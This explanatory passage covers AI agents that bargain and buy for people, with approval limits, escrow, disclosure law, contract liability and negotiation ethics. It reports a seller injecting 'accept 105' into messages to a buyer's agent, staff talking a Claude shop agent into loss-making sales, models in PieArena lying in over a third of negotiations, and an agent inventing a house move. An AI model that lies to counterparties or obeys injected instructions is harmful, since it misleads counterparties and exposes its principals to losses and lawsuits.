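A buyer with only one seller can name a price and refuse to discuss it. With the same range of costs and a part worth 100, the buyer's best single price is 85. The seller accepts half the time, and the buyer gains 7.5 on average. Persuasion can't change the outcome, but half of the worthwhile deals fail, which loses a quarter of the possible surplus. The buyer can reduce this loss by basing the price on what similar sellers have recently accepted, as some GLEE entrants did.

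Other rules, such as MACH Alliance's wait for every supplier's final answer, cost only a little time.

### Approval and escrow

A2A lets an agent pause a task when it needs a person's approval. If the agent is working for another agent, the request can pass up the chain until it reaches someone with authority. As Ghumare explains, pausing a task doesn't authorise anything, and approval for one step doesn't carry over to later messages.

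A firm might require human approval for payments above 200 dollars. A seller could then send six invoices for 190 dollars each and collect 1,140 without anyone looking, so the firm also needs a limit on the total. The person approving a payment should see the terms from the order form, because a manipulated model may write a misleading summary. Approval takes staff time, and some quotations will expire before it is given. There seem to be no published figures on how many deals firms lose this way.

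Fixed procedures can help before anyone has to approve a sale. In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, employees talked a Claude agent running a shop into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the second phase, making the agent follow set procedures helped most, but Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with newer models, so it is hard to say how much the procedures achieved alone.

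A buyer that fears non-delivery can use escrow. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, which Mao and colleagues describe, the two agents sign the agreed terms, and the protocol holds the payment and the goods or work until a third agent has judged whether they match the terms. The buyer doesn't have to know who the seller is, but it has to trust the judging agent, which a dishonest seller may try to deceive or control.

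### Laws on disclosing an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty doesn't extend to a buyer's agent that exchanges messages with a seller's agent, and the article doesn't require the seller to name its model or reveal its prompt.

A narrower California rule, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale. In Project Deal, one agent told another that it had been busy moving house. An operator who meant to deceive could face legal trouble if their agent said the same to a human stranger.

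Jiaxin Pei, a researcher on the consumer-purchase experiments, told Stanford HAI that firms should be more open about their use of AI and that this might require new policy.

### Who has to honour the deal

The law has dealt with contracts made by software for decades, but there are few rules on how AI agents should behave when they do business on people's behalf. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the Financial Times report on Anthropic's talks with law firms, reports that the company said in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for such agents do not yet exist.

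Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The law treats the software as its user's tool, so the user must normally honor the contract. The buyer whose agent paid 900 dollars for an iPhone on a budget of 500 would therefore probably be bound by the purchase, because the seller could not have known the budget. A firm that wants a person to approve its contracts should tell the other side before bargaining starts that only a signed purchase order counts as acceptance.

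The answer may differ when one side knows something has gone wrong. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, allowed the trading firm B2C2's software to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the sales, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer knew when writing and running the program. That test suits software that follows fixed rules but is harder to apply to a language model, which may exploit a mistake in a way that nobody at the firm foresaw.

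Under the United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this. A seller that had injected "accept 105" into its message would find it hard to claim ignorance. However, the model law has no force until a country enacts it.

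### Bluffs and false statements

A firm can be liable for what its agent says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because its website's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but few courts are likely to excuse a firm because software made the false statement.

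Some untrue statements in a negotiation are lawful. A buyer that says "85 is the most we can pay" when its limit is 95 is usually only bluffing. An invented fact is more serious. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a Massachusetts court let a tenant sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by inventing a rival's offer. Some models in PieArena lied in more than a third of cases, and an agent that falsely writes "another customer has offered 90" could expose its principal to a similar claim. To sue, the injured side would have to discover the lie and find the agent's owner, which a credential would make easier.

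An easy precaution against the wholesaler, also based on the law on misrepresentation, is to ask each company to declare that it has no connection with the other bidders. A dishonest wholesaler may sign anyway, but it has then made a false statement of fact. Without the declaration, the three quotations might mislead the buyer even if every sentence in them is true.

### How an agent should treat the other side

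A lawful agent can still bargain in ways its principal would dislike, which is the subject of Anthropic's consultation of law firms, made public in October 2026. Lawyers have long had to serve a client without cheating the opponent. The American Bar Association's model rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side. Under an official comment, estimates of value and statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as such facts. So American lawyers may usually bluff about a client's limit, but they may not invent a rival bid.

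The exception works because experienced negotiators expect such bluffs, but language models may not. The uninformed agents in the rice and soap trades were slightly too trusting, so an agent that bluffs to them exploits something closer to naivety than a shared custom. Anthropic hasn't published the norms it has in mind, so it is unclear whether they would follow the lawyers' rule or a stricter one.

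According to Colliander, Anthropic has explored the idea of having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. AP2's mandates already record what an agent may buy. The signed document could add rules of conduct, which the principal could show to the other side without revealing a price. The counterpart would still have to trust that the model follows them.

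An agent that deals fairly may do almost as well for its principal as a ruthless one. In Project Swap, Colliander reports, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than agents also told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Upgrading from Haiku to Opus raised scores by six times as much. A considerate agent might lose more against hostile strangers.

Anthropic's researchers also compare agents with human intermediaries. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. But an operator can change an agent's prompt the day after it is certified, so the certificate would have to cover the prompt as well as the model, or specify which changes require a new test.

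Even good norms need someone to enforce them between companies. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between agents from different platforms. If a supplier's agent then lost money to a rule-breaking buying agent from another platform, the supplier would have to go to court. A signed mandate and proof of who owns the buying agent would help more there than any guess about its model.
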